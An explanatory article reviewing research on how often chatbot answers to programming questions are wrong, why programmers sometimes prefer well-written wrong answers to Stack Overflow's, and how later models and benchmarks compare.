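# Why programmers sometimes prefer well-written but wrong chatbot answers, and who catches the errors

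## How programmers get answers, and how their judgement of those answers is measured

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many programmers have asked a chatbot where they would once have searched for an answer by another programmer. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) showed twelve programmers answers of both kinds. The programmers preferred the chatbot's answer about 35% of the time, and 77% of the chatbot answers they preferred contained errors. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) found that people who coded with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

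Both studies were small and used AI systems that are now several generations old. It is still disputed how much of the preference came from good writing and how much from the difficulty of checking the answers. It is also disputed whether the security result holds for other tools and more experienced people. Another, practical question is who notices an error when the person who asked did not.

### A public thread and a private answer

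Stack Overflow is a public question-and-answer website for programmers, founded in 2008. Someone posts a question, usually with the failing code, and other members write answers. Readers can comment underneath, for instance to point out a case the answer misses. Slashdot's *Spolsky's Software Q-and-A Site*, a notice from the site's launch, said that members could also edit questions and answers for clarity and vote them up or down for correctness, so that good answers appear near the top.

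Only the person who asked a question can mark an answer as accepted, and they can accept only one. According to Stack Overflow's help page *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, acceptance shows only that the answer worked for the asker personally. Some askers never come back to accept an answer, and others don't move the mark when a better one arrives. Members have long argued over what acceptance means. *Accepted answers*, a post on the network's discussion site, Meta Stack Exchange, noted that the tick's label referred to the "best answer" while the site's About page said acceptance did not mean an answer was the best. Most sites in the network pin the accepted answer to the top of the page, but Stack Overflow does not, according to Meta Stack Exchange's guide for members, so an answer with more votes can appear above the accepted one.

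For researchers, the accepted answer is the obvious human standard for judging a chatbot's answer. It is a good standard because at least one person tried the solution and found that it worked, but it can still be wrong. Kabir and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers with the accepted ones and also consulted official documentation, tutorials and blog posts.

A programmer who asks a chatbot gets one answer within seconds, and nobody else reads it. Kabir and colleagues suggest that people like to avoid the embarrassment of asking in public and the risk of a rude reply, and that they value being able to rephrase a question and try again. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, points out that an old thread carried a date, downvotes and perhaps a remark that the solution had stopped working in version 3. A chatbot's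 private answer comes with none of these. The user can ask the chatbot to check its own work, and a coding agent (an AI system that can run programs as well as write them) may test the code first, but neither check brings in another person with a different experience of the problem.

The move from Stack Overflow to chatbots has been large. By KIberblick's count, members posted 207,169 new questions on the site in March 2014, its busiest month, compared with 109,120 in November 2022 and 969 in September 2026. The number had already fallen by almost half when ChatGPT appeared, and many programmers blame the site's habit of closing questions quickly and its harsh treatment of beginners. The decline is clear, but the exact counts shift a little because the public database leaves out questions that have since disappeared from the site. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*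 (2026), for example, has a higher figure for that month than the 1,175 KIberblick got from a later query.

Some programmers still read old answers on Stack Overflow, although they post fewer new questions. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 83% of respondents said they search online for answers and 70% said they ask an AI. While 64% visit Stack Overflow less often for simple questions, 16% visit more often to check the source of an AI's answer. The company emphasizes this second group in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), describing the site as a place where developers verify what an AI has told them. But 16% is a modest share, and the survey probably overstates how much developers use the site. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that respondents choose to take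 part, and that frequent users of Stack Overflow are more likely to see the invitation.

When Stack Overflow (2026) asked survey respondents how far they trust AI output at work, 48% chose the answer that they trust it when they can easily verify it. That is a sensible policy if programmers can tell which answers they are able to verify, and if they verify them well. The experiments matter because a survey cannot establish either point.

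### Correct, comprehensive, preferred, secure

Researchers measure four properties of an answer separately, and the four can occur in any combination.

Studies define a correct answer differently. Kabir and colleagues called an answer correct only if it contained no factual, conceptual, code or terminology errors, so one false sentence made an answer wrong even if its program worked. Perry and colleagues graded only code, based on what it did. In an encryption task, a solution was correct if it could encrypt and decrypt messages of any length. Percentages of wrong answers under these two rules are therefore not comparable.

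In the Purdue University study, Kabir and colleagues considered an answer comprehensive if it addressed every part of the question and provided a complete solution. They scored this separately from correctness, so a comprehensive answer could still be wrong.

Security concerns what an attacker could do with the code. One task in the Stanford University experiment by Perry and colleagues was to write a function that adds a student's name and age to a database. A function that pastes the name straight into the SQL command adds the student, so it is correct. But a malicious user can type part of a command in place of a name, and the database will execute it. This flaw is called SQL injection. The graders also saw code that had no security mistake but failed to add the student.

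Preference is different because it is a fact about the reader. A reader may reasonably prefer an answer that explains the idea well but contains a small error over a correct line of code with no explanation. So choosing a wrong answer does not prove that the reader missed the error.

Here is an invented case. A programmer has a list of customer numbers in order of arrival and wants to remove the repeats in Python without disturbing the order. A chatbot replies, in clear and friendly prose, that a set holds each value only once, and that turning the list into a set and back again will therefore drop the repeats and keep the order. It offers one line:

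```python
unique = list(set(customers))
```

The programmer tries the line on 1, 2, 2, 3 and correctly gets 1, 2, 3. But a Python set does not preserve order. Given 3, 1, 3, 2, the same line returns 1, 2, 3 in the standard version of Python instead of 3, 1, 2, with no error message. The answer covers both parts of the question, reads well and runs, and the programmer's one test could not expose the mistake. On a public thread someone might have commented that `list(dict.fromkeys(customers))` keeps the order, but in a private chat the mistake stays until a customer complains about the queue.

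### Counting preferences and missed errors

The preference share is the fraction of comparisons in which readers choose one kind of answer over another, such as the chatbot's over the human's. Reports often also give the fraction of those preferred chatbot answers that were wrong. This second number is more striking, but it means little by itself because it depends on how many of the chatbot answers were wrong to begin with.

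Suppose two readers compare a chatbot answer with a human answer on each of ten questions. Each reader prefers the chatbot answer four times, and three of those four answers are wrong.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong chatbot answers on offer | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Chatbot answers preferred | 4 | 4 |
| Share of those that were wrong | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Wrong chatbot answers preferred | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
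| Correct chatbot answers preferred | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |

Reader A slightly prefers correct answers but had very few to choose from; picking at random would have given 80% wrong answers. Reader B accepted every wrong answer and rejected nearly all the correct ones. The figure is 75% for both readers, so interpreting it requires the base rate, the share of wrong answers among all those on offer.

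The 77% from Purdue should also be compared with a baseline. ChatGPT answered five of the study's eight questions wrongly, so if participants had ignored correctness, about 63% of the chatbot answers they chose would have been wrong. This baseline is approximate because most participants did not complete all eight questions. The reported 77% is about 14 percentage points higher, which is much less dramatic than the 77% looks on its own.

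A more direct measure is the detection rate, the share of wrong answers that a reader recognises as wrong. Someone who reads ten wrong answers and rejects six has a detection rate of 60%. A reader who distrusts everything will score 100%, so researchers also need to count how many correct answers the same reader rejected. Where participants rate correctness on a scale from 1 to 5, as they did at Purdue, researchers have to decide which ratings count as spotting the error.

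Self-rated confidence is how sure people say they are when a researcher asks. Perry and colleagues asked participants to rate how correct and how secure they thought each of their solutions was. People are overconfident when they rate their code higher than its measured quality justifies, so a high rating is not a fault if the code is good. Overconfidence is hard to measure for one person, because a rating of "4 out of 5" can't be converted exactly into a count of security flaws. Comparing groups is easier. If people with an assistant rate their code as more secure than people without one do, but their code is in fact less secure, then their judgement is flawed whatever the scale means.

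### Comparing people fairly

Such a comparison needs a control group, people who do the same tasks without the tool being studied. Perry and colleagues at Stanford assigned participants at random and, after exclusions, had 33 with the AI assistant and 14 without it. Assignment has to be random because, if participants chose for themselves, the less experienced might all choose the assistant, and their inexperience would then look like an effect of the tool. Both groups could use the web, so the experiment compared the assistant plus the web with the web alone.

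The Purdue study instead used a within-subjects design, meaning that each participant rated both a ChatGPT answer and a human answer to the same question. The answers appeared in random order with identical formatting. Someone who rates harshly will tend to do so for both answers, so differences between participants largely cancel out, and a small study can detect smaller effects than it otherwise could.

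A drawback of showing participants both answers is that the first influences how they read the second. It also made this study less like real life. Four of the twelve participants told Kabir and colleagues that they had looked for errors by comparing the two answers and asking which made more sense. A programmer alone with a chatbot has no second answer to compare, so the part of the detection rate that came from comparison may not carry over to ordinary use.

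When researchers compare two groups on a yes-or-no outcome, they often report an odds ratio. Odds are the number of people with the outcome divided by the number without it. If 20 programmers use an assistant and 10 of them write code with a vulnerability, their odds are 10 to 10, or 1. If 5 of 20 programmers without an assistant do so, their odds are 5 to 15, or one third. The odds ratio is 1 divided by one third, or 3. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. In this example, the programmers with an assistant are twice as likely to write vulnerable code (50% versus 25%), although readers commonly take an odds ratio of 3 to mean "three times as likely". Researchers use odds ratios because logistic regression produces them directly. This statistical model estimates the effect of one factor, such as having an assistant, while holding others constant, such as years of experience.

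Any two groups will differ somewhat by luck. A significance test calculates the p-value, which is how often luck would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if the thing under study made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. If 15 of 20 programmers prefer one answer to another, the p-value is about 0.04, but if 14 do, it is about 0.12. One person's choice can therefore determine whether the result counts as significant, which is a good reason not to treat 0.05 as the border between true and false.

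Statistical significance also doesn't measure the size of an effect. With 200 programmers, a split of 115 to 85 would be significant, though the preference is much weaker than 15 out of 20. The calculation also assumes that the choices are independent, and if twelve people judge five answers each, their sixty judgements are not. Running many tests adds another problem, because of twenty comparisons with no real difference behind them, one will on average have a p-value below 0.05. For this reason, Perry and colleagues, who fitted a separate regression for each task, applied a standard correction that sets a stricter threshold. Small studies can also miss real effects. With 14 people in a control group, even a fairly large effect can easily fall short of significance, so a null result is weak evidence that the tool does no harm.

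## How often chatbot answers to programming questions were wrong

Kabir and colleagues audited 517 ChatGPT answers to programming questions and found at least one error in 52% of them. This audit was separate from their study of twelve programmers. The answers came from GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, so the figure is out of date. By late 2024 the best models failed far less often on similar questions.

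### Choosing and labelling the answers

The researchers drew their questions from Stack Overflow's public database of March 2023. They ranked the questions by page views and sampled from the top tenth, the middle and the bottom tenth. Questions in the top group averaged about 28,750 views, and those in the bottom group averaged 42. From each group, they took questions posted before and after 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, to see whether the model did worse on material missing from its training data. They also balanced the sample by type, with 175 conceptual questions (what something means or how it works), 170 how-to questions and 172 debugging questions (why some code fails). They used a small machine-learning model to classify the questions by title, then checked the results by hand.

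A balanced sample is useful for comparing kinds of questions, but it doesn't represent what programmers usually ask. A third of the 517 questions had hardly been viewed. Weighting each answer by its question's page views would give an error rate of about 45%, determined almost entirely by the popular questions. The paper's 5% margin of error accounts for random variation in sampling, but not for the decision to balance the sample.

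For each question, the researchers pasted the title, text and tags into a new chat and kept the first reply. They asked no follow-up questions, so the audit measures only first answers. ChatGPT words its answers differently each time, so a second attempt might have been better or worse, and a real user whose code still failed could have told ChatGPT about the problem.

Two of the authors then checked the answers sentence by sentence against the accepted ones and other sources, and attached labels such as "factual error" or "redundant". To check that they were applying the labels in the same way, they both labelled the same answers and calculated Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

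$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If two people agree on 90% of labels and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. The researchers' first attempt reached only 0.45. They discussed their disagreements, merged overlapping labels and tightened definitions until they reached 0.83 on twenty new answers, which is high for a task like this.

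The two readers then divided the remaining answers between them, so roughly nine in ten answers were judged by only one of them. The labelling took about 216 hours, or 25 minutes per answer. The readers took far more care than most programmers would, but they knew they were looking for ChatGPT's mistakes. They did not label the accepted answers for errors, so the audit provides no human error rate to compare with the 52%.

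### What was wrong with them

The table shows the main results of the audit by Kabir and colleagues. "Wordy" means that the answer contained something redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary.

| Questions | Wrong | Comprehensive | Wordy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 517 | 52% | 65% | 77% |
| Most viewed | 45% | 64% | 84% |
| Average views | 54% | 64% | 74% |
| Least viewed | 58% | 66% | 72% |
| Posted before ChatGPT's release | 47% | 68% | 83% |
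| Posted after it | 58% | 61% | 71% |
| Conceptual | 52% | 64% | 84% |
| How-to | 53% | 67% | 87% |
| Debugging | 55% | 63% | 60% |

ChatGPT's answers were comprehensive 65% of the time and wrong 52% of the time, so at least 17% were both comprehensive and wrong. They averaged 266 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 214 for the human answers, which varied much more in length.

Of the wrong answers, 54% contained a conceptual error, 36% a factual error, 28% a code error and 12% a terminology error. The percentages add up to more than 100% because an answer could contain several kinds. Kabir and colleagues used "conceptual error" to mean a failure to understand the question. When someone asked how to use public and private access modifiers, for example, ChatGPT explained the benefits of encapsulation, the general principle behind them. Factual errors included links to pages that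 did not exist and claims that a library function would solve a problem when it would not. An answer had a code error if its code did not work or gave the wrong output. One terminology error was a `perl` header on a piece of Python code.

The labellers found code errors in about 15% of all the answers, so they attributed no fault to the code in most of the wrong answers. Those answers had errors in the explanation or addressed a different problem. A programmer who checks only that the code runs would miss many of these errors.

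Of the code errors, 48% were wrong logic, 39% were wrong use of a library or programming interface, 11% were incomplete code, and only 2% were syntax errors, which a computer reports immediately. (The paper's discussion section gives the same percentages as if they applied to all the code ChatGPT wrote, which seems inconsistent with how few answers had a code error.) One faulty program contained a loop that would run only while a number was both below 0 and above 10, which is valid code but can never run. Another program kept lowering a variable inside a loop until the program divided by zero.

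An answer could be wrong without containing any bad code. In one question, someone wrote that "the file upload area" on their web page was not working, and included the page's HTML and JavaScript. They meant that the upload control was not showing. ChatGPT's answer instead addressed a problem with uploading a file. It suggested setting the file path, finding the file on the computer, and checking the browser's rules on requests between different websites. Problems with any of these can stop an upload, so the answer might have looked sensible to someone who had not read the code. The posted code contained the evidence for the human answer, which was to give the file input field a suitable `id`, the label a script uses to find an element on the page.

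Kabir and colleagues attribute such mistakes to how a language model works. GPT-3.5 produced its answer one token at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution, and could not run the program to see what happened. They also think the model often focused on the wrong part of a long question. These explanations are plausible, but the audit did not test them.

### Why popular and older questions fared better

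The error rate rose from 45% on the most viewed questions to 58% on the least viewed, and from 47% on questions posted before ChatGPT's release to 58% on later ones. Both differences were statistically significant. The error rate also varied between conceptual, how-to and debugging questions, but those differences could be due to chance.

The likely reason is the text that language models learn from. A popular programming problem appears in several Stack Overflow threads, in tutorials and in other people's code, while an obscure one may appear once or never. A question from 2023 may concern a version of a library that did not exist when OpenAI collected the training text. Some of the older accepted answers were probably in that text, so part of ChatGPT's success on older questions may have been recall.

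Kabir and colleagues could not inspect the training data, and popular questions may be easier to answer for other reasons. They tend to be general and clearly worded, whereas a question with 42 views may depend on one person's unusual setup, which could make it harder for anyone to answer. The effect of a question's date is stronger evidence for the training-data explanation, because the researchers also balanced the sample for popularity.

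Readers could not have spotted these errors from an answer's length or completeness. Answers to popular questions were wordier than the rest and more often correct. Across groups, the share of comprehensive answers stayed between 61% and 68%, while the share of wrong ones ranged from 45% to 58%.

### How much the strict rule matters

Because one false sentence was enough to make an answer wrong, longer answers had more chances to fail. Suppose an answer has twelve sentences and each has a 6% chance of containing an error, independently of the others. The chance that all twelve are right is 0.94^12, or about 48%, so about 52% of such answers would be wrong even though 94% of their sentences were true. Real errors come in clusters, and Kabir and colleagues observed that some answers were mostly wrong while others had only a few bad lines. Their 52% figure includes both kinds of answer, so it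 shouldn't be read as the share that would have left a programmer stuck.

Under the rule, an answer could be correct even if it solved the problem differently from the accepted one. ChatGPT's answer differed from the accepted one in 78% of cases, for example in its facts, its code or the number of solutions it offered. Since 48% of the answers were correct, at least 26% must have been both different and correct. Almost half of the correct debugging answers used different logic or a different library to get the same output.

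### Formal, assured and rarely negative

The same paper includes an analysis of how the answers were written. Kabir and colleagues took another 2,000 Stack Overflow questions at random, had GPT-3.5 answer them, and compared the wording with that of the accepted answers. They used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that counts words in categories defined by psychologists. "Because" counts towards causation, for instance, and "perhaps" towards tentativeness. For each category they calculated the relative difference:

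$$\text{relative difference} = \frac{\text{ChatGPT average} - \text{Stack Overflow average}}{\text{Stack Overflow average}}$$

The study found a relative difference of about +24% for causal words, which is what you would get if human answers contained 10 per thousand words and ChatGPT's contained 12.4. Relative differences can make small changes in rare words look large. ChatGPT used 83% fewer fillers such as "I mean", but a fall from six to one per ten thousand words would also be about 83%, and few readers would notice it.

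ChatGPT's answers scored 21% higher than human answers on analytic language and 13% higher on "clout", a measure of confident and influential wording. They had 34% fewer words for negative emotion and 54% fewer informal words. Kabir and colleagues noticed phrases like "this will certainly fix it" in ChatGPT's answers, where people wrote "btw" and "I guess". Across the whole sample, however, ChatGPT did not use more words expressing certainty. It used 10% fewer tentative words, so its confident tone came at least partly from hedging less. The researchers also concluded that people warned more often about a solution's side effects. Such warnings are useful even when they make an answer sound less assured.

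A second program classified the sentiment of each whole answer. It rated 85% of ChatGPT's answers as positive, compared with 73% of the human ones. It rated only 2 of 2,000 ChatGPT answers and 21 of 2,000 human answers as negative. The low number of negative human answers is unsurprising, despite Stack Overflow's reputation for rudeness, because the study used accepted answers, which had pleased the person asking, and left out the comments underneath.

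Nobody had checked whether these 2,000 ChatGPT answers were correct, so the analysis can't show that GPT-3.5's wrong answers sounded more confident than its right ones. If they sounded the same, tone would not help readers judge whether an answer was correct.

### Human answers have flaws too

Treating an accepted answer as the standard assumes that it is a good one, which *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) gives some reason to doubt. When several AI models ranked the answers people had posted to a question, they put the accepted answer first in only 48% to 68% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. The models may have ranked badly, and a question can have two equally good answers, but the accepted answer is not always obviously the best.

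*Can ChatGPT replace StackOverflow?* (2023) cites a 2018 study which found that 31% of the code examples in Stack Overflow answers misused programming interfaces in ways that could make the code behave unexpectedly. It also cites a 2016 finding that most of the site's examples don't compile. This is less worrying than it sounds, since people often post only the lines that matter and expect the reader to supply the rest.

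Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024), in *Just another copy and paste?*, compared the security of code from Stack Overflow and ChatGPT. They collected Stack Overflow answers, written between 2008 and 2017, to security-related Java questions and gave the same questions to GPT-3.5. They then searched the code for known types of flaw with CodeQL, a GitHub tool that examines code without running it. CodeQL needs code that compiles, and only 216 of the 3,739 pieces of Stack Overflow code did. Applying the same requirement to ChatGPT's code left 108 pairs.

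CodeQL reported 248 vulnerabilities in the ChatGPT code and 302 in the Stack Overflow code. Hamer and colleagues describe this as 20% fewer, a figure that matches the difference divided by the average of the two counts. Measured in the usual way, against the Stack Overflow total, the reduction is 18%. (A sentence in the paper's conclusion has ChatGPT producing more vulnerabilities, which contradicts its results.)

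Even the 18% is weak evidence that ChatGPT was safer. The difference in total flaws was statistically significant, but that test assumes that flaws occur independently, when in fact they cluster. One Stack Overflow snippet had 24. When the researchers compared the two snippets in each pair, the difference was not significant (p = 0.25). At least one flaw appeared in 87 of the 108 ChatGPT snippets and 83 of the 108 Stack Overflow snippets, which is not a significant difference either.

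The two sources had different flaws. CodeQL found hard-coded passwords or keys 36 times in ChatGPT's code and 20 times in the Stack Overflow code. Weak cryptography was the most common problem in both, with 95 cases from ChatGPT and 122 from Stack Overflow. Random-number generators with badly managed seeds appeared 16 times in the Stack Overflow code and never in ChatGPT's. Only a quarter of the distinct flaws occurred in both versions of the same snippet.

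About four in five snippets in each group had a flaw, but that rate does not apply to Stack Overflow in general. Hamer and colleagues chose questions about security because such code has more opportunities to be insecure, and they regard their counts as an upper bound. Some of the human answers were also many years old, and cryptography standards had changed since they were written. CodeQL also flags code-quality problems, such as a comparison that is always true, which may not be useful to an attacker. Even so, the study undermines the idea that copying from Stack Overflow was the safe alternative to copying from a chatbot.

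### What later models changed

Researchers have since tested many newer models and found large improvements on Stack Overflow questions. But these tests grade answers by different rules from the Purdue audit, and none of those described here repeats that audit with a newer model, so they can't be used to update the 52% figure.

Kabir and colleagues gave GPT-4 a random 21 of the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and it answered 6 correctly. If GPT-4 had corrected the same share of all GPT-3.5's wrong answers and made no new mistakes, its error rate would have been about 37%. But 21 questions are too few for a reliable estimate, and the researchers did not test GPT-4 on the questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly, where it might have made new mistakes.

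Recently published studies may still test older models. Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2025), in *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions*, tested GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-7b, a small model from Meta that people can run on their own computers. They began the work in May 2023, when GPT-4 was available only to paying subscribers and some developers. They measured how similar each model's answers were to the accepted answers in wording and meaning. GPT-3.5's answers were significantly closer in wording than LLaMA's. Both models had trouble with questions about frameworks and libraries.

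Da Silva and colleagues use the accepted answer as a proxy for a reliable one. But in the Purdue audit, at least a quarter of ChatGPT's answers differed from the accepted answer and were still correct. A wrong answer can also closely resemble a right one, since changing `<` to `<=` may be enough to break a program. The scores in Da Silva's study are therefore a poor guide to how often the models were wrong, although its finding about frameworks and libraries is consistent with the Purdue result on wrong library use.

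*StackEval* (Shah, Genc and Araci, 2024) gives a better view of progress because it puts GPT-3.5 and its successors through the same test. Its main set has 925 Stack Overflow questions from January 2018 to September 2023, covering 25 programming languages. A second set has questions from September 2023 to May 2024. An AI model graded each answer from 0 to 3 by comparing it with the accepted one. A grade of 2 or 3 meant that the answer was acceptable because it would let the user proceed without further help. An acceptable answer could contain small inaccuracies, but any code had to work without editing.

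| Model | Acceptable answers, older questions | Acceptable answers, newer questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.4% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 74.2% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 55.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.5% | 76.3% |
| o1-preview | 95.5% | 83.0% |

On the older questions, the share of unacceptable answers fell from 46% for GPT-3.5 to under 5% for o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons step by step before it answers. On the newer questions, it fell from 78% to 17%. Every model in the table did worse on the newer questions, as GPT-3.5 had at Purdue, but the gap narrowed from 32 percentage points for GPT-3.5 to about 13 for o1-preview. The newer questions are a fairer test because their answers are less likely to have been in the training data.

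These percentages aren't directly comparable with those of the Purdue audit. On questions posted after ChatGPT's release, Kabir and colleagues judged 42% of GPT-3.5's answers fully correct, while Shah and colleagues found only 22% of its answers to their newer questions acceptable, even though their rule allowed small errors. The questions and graders were different, and those differences evidently affected the results more than the wording of the rule did.

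The AI grader is another weakness. Shah and colleagues compared several candidate graders with human experts on 136 questions. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, agreed with the experts 84% of the time about whether an answer was acceptable, but it needed to see the accepted answer to do that well. A difference of two or three points between models therefore means little, though the jump from GPT-3.5 to o1-preview is far too large for grading errors to explain.

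Questions about a programmer's own project remained harder for the models of 2025. *RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) contains 15 questions based on reviewers' comments on proposed changes to real software. In one, a C++ programmer had switched from the usual square brackets to a function called `at` to look up a value in a map, and the reviewer wanted to know why. Square brackets add an entry if the key is missing, so C++ does not allow them in a method that promises to leave the object unchanged. A good answer had to explain this and recognise that the key would never be missing in this program. An answer lost points if it listed missing keys as an important concern, although the warning would be sound advice in most other programs.

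Three people graded every answer from 20 models. The best, Grok 4, earned 69% of the points, and the average was 60%. No model answered more than 2 of the 15 questions fully correctly in all three attempts. On average, the models stated something false or invented on 58% of the questions, with Grok 4 at 40% and OpenAI's o3 at 67%. These rates are close to the Purdue figure, but the questions are much harder than the typical Stack Overflow question, and there are only 15 of them. The companies have since replaced the models.

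Mohammed and colleagues also tried an AI grader but rejected it. The human graders' scores had a reliability of 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement. The AI grader's was 0.71, and some of its scores were off by more than 20%. AI graders seem to do better with narrower questions, such as whether a response contains a solution. *XYBench* (2026), which draws partly on Stack Overflow, tests how models respond when a question rests on a misconception. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for judgments like this, and across 500 responses Claude agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

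Models from 2024 and 2025 also made mistakes on factual questions. In *CodeSimpleQA* (2025), a test of factual knowledge about programming and computing, o3 scored an average of 62, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning 55, and GPT-4o 51. GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to 83% of the older Stack Overflow questions in the test by Shah and colleagues.

A model's error rate depends heavily on what people ask it. In *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (2026), five OpenAI models wrote programs for 13 exercises, each with one correct output. The choice of exercise predicted success better than the choice of model, partly because there were more exercises than models. GPT-4.1 was right nearly every time, but when Mohammed and colleagues tested it and 19 other models on questions about real projects, none scored above 70%.

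## Which answers twelve programmers preferred, and which errors they missed

In the Purdue user study, twelve programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with accepted Stack Overflow answers and usually preferred the human answer. They also missed about two in five of ChatGPT's wrong answers. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) first reported these results in *Who Answers It Better?*, a preprint of their 2024 paper. They concluded that polite, well-organised writing had helped to hide the errors, which is plausible, but their study could not test it. Researchers who used other questions found quite different preferences.

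### Eight questions in twenty minutes

Seven of the participants were graduate students, four were undergraduates and one was a software engineer. The researchers recruited them by word of mouth. Eight called themselves proficient programmers, three competent and one a beginner. Nine used Stack Overflow very often or all the time, but only three used ChatGPT very often, and four never used it.

The researchers took eight questions from their audit, five that ChatGPT had answered wrongly and three that it had answered correctly. Three of the eight were about JavaScript, two about HTML and CSS (languages used to build web pages), and one each about C++, PHP and Python. Because the researchers chose the proportion of wrong answers, we can't infer from the results how often programmers prefer wrong answers in ordinary use.

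For each question, participants first rated their own knowledge of the topic. They then read two answers, one at a time, and scored each from 1 to 5 for correctness, comprehensiveness, conciseness and usefulness before moving on. After that they chose the answer they preferred, guessed which one a machine had written, said which answer, if either, was incorrect, and rated their confidence. Participants could search the web, read documentation and run code, but not consult Stack Overflow or ChatGPT.

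Each participant had 20 minutes and used all of it. They didn't have to finish, and they could skip topics they didn't know. Together they produced 56 pairs of ratings, so they had on average a little over four minutes per question to read two answers, check them and fill in the form. A researcher then spent about ten minutes with each participant going over the responses and asking for their reasons.

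### Two to one for the human answer

The table gives the preferences and average scores that Kabir and colleagues reported.

| | Stack Overflow | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 65.18% | 34.82% |
| Correctness | 4.41 | 3.21 |
| Usefulness | 4.21 | 3.42 |
| Conciseness | 4.16 | 3.69 |
| Comprehensiveness | 3.89 | 3.98 |

The ratings differed most on correctness, where ChatGPT's answers scored 1.2 points lower. The differences in usefulness and conciseness were also statistically significant, but the small difference in comprehensiveness was not. So the participants noticed, on the whole, that ChatGPT's answers were less reliable. In the interviews, ten of the twelve named correctness as a main reason for their preferences.

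ChatGPT won a third of the comparisons although most of its answers were wrong, but this needs no special explanation, because accepted answers also lose fairly often to other human answers. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, evaluators read two Stack Overflow answers to the same question, without votes or other information from the site, and agreed with the site's choice of best answer 66% of the time. The questions and answers in that study were short, so the close match with Purdue's 65% may be a coincidence.

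Participants weren't told which answer came from ChatGPT, but they identified it correctly 80.75% of the time. Ten said that its language style helped, and seven mentioned length. Five looked for errors that a person would be unlikely to make, and five looked for tricks that only an experienced person would know. Because participants could usually recognize ChatGPT's answers, their general opinions of it could have raised or lowered their ratings.

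### Were participants drawn to wrong answers?

Of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, 77.27% were wrong, apparently 17 out of 22. The baseline was 62.5% (five wrong answers in eight), so someone who chose 22 ChatGPT answers without regard to correctness would pick about 14 wrong ones on average, about three fewer than the participants did.

An excess of that size could easily be luck. If each choice has a 62.5% chance of landing on a wrong answer, the probability of getting 17 or more wrong answers out of 22 is

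$$\sum_{k=17}^{22}\binom{22}{k}(0.625)^k(0.375)^{22-k}\approx 0.11$$

This calculation assumes that the choices were independent and that participants rated all eight questions equally often. Under the same assumptions, 35 of the 56 pairs would have included a wrong ChatGPT answer. Fixing that number at 35, instead of leaving it to chance, gives about 6%. Both results are above the conventional 5% threshold, and both are probably too low, since one person's choices tend to resemble each other.

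The assumption that every question was rated equally often is also doubtful. All participants saw the questions in the same order, and most ran out of time, so the early questions probably got more ratings. If everyone had rated only the first five, and ChatGPT had answered four of those wrongly, the baseline would be 80%. Participants would then have chosen slightly fewer wrong answers than expected by chance.

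On these figures, participants preferred ChatGPT's answer more often when it was wrong (17 of 35, or 49%) than when it was correct (5 of 21, or 24%). Good writing would explain this difference only if ChatGPT had written its wrong answers better than its correct ones. A more likely explanation is that the eight questions differed in other ways, such as how well the human had answered them. One unhelpful accepted answer could have led several participants to prefer ChatGPT's.

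The published percentages are not all consistent with each other. If there were 56 preferences, 34.82% would be 19.5 of them, which might mean that one response counted as half. But 77.27% suggests 22 preferred ChatGPT answers. Participants missed 39.34% of the wrong answers, which can't be a fraction of 56, because the smallest whole numbers that give that percentage are 24 out of 61. Averaging percentages across participants could produce such figures, though that is a guess.

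The preprint is also inconsistent about how often participants preferred ChatGPT's answers. Its abstract gives 39.34%, but its results section gives 34.82% and uses 39.34% for the missed errors. Someone may have copied the wrong number into the abstract. By either figure, participants preferred the human answer more than 60% of the time.

### The missed errors

Participants recognised 60.66% of the wrong answers. Ten said they had read an answer looking for flaws in its logic, and seven had searched for unfamiliar terms or read documentation. Kabir and colleagues observed that participants tended to catch obvious errors and miss those that required documentation or a programming environment to check. But two participants accepted and preferred an answer with an obvious error.

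An example of a wrong answer in the paper's appendix gives an idea of the work involved. A beginner's C++ program asked the user for a position in a list of ten numbers and a value to store there. The positions ran from 0 to 9. The program was supposed to stop if the user typed any other position, but it crashed instead. It contained these two conditions, where `||` means "or":

```cpp
if (i >= 0 || i < 10)    // store the value
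if (i < 0 || i >= 10)    // print a message and stop
```

Every number is at least 0 or less than 10, so the first condition is always true. If the user types 12, the program tries to store a value outside the list. The human answer gave the correct fix, which was to change "or" to "and" in the first line.

ChatGPT recommended the same change in the second line. No number is both below 0 and at least 10, so the program would still write outside the list and would now never stop. ChatGPT had recognised a common beginner's mistake but put the correction in the wrong place. It added that its new condition was "not possible", without treating this as a problem. Readers can find the error by following the number 12 through both lines, but they can easily accept the answer if they only check whether the explanation sounds familiar.

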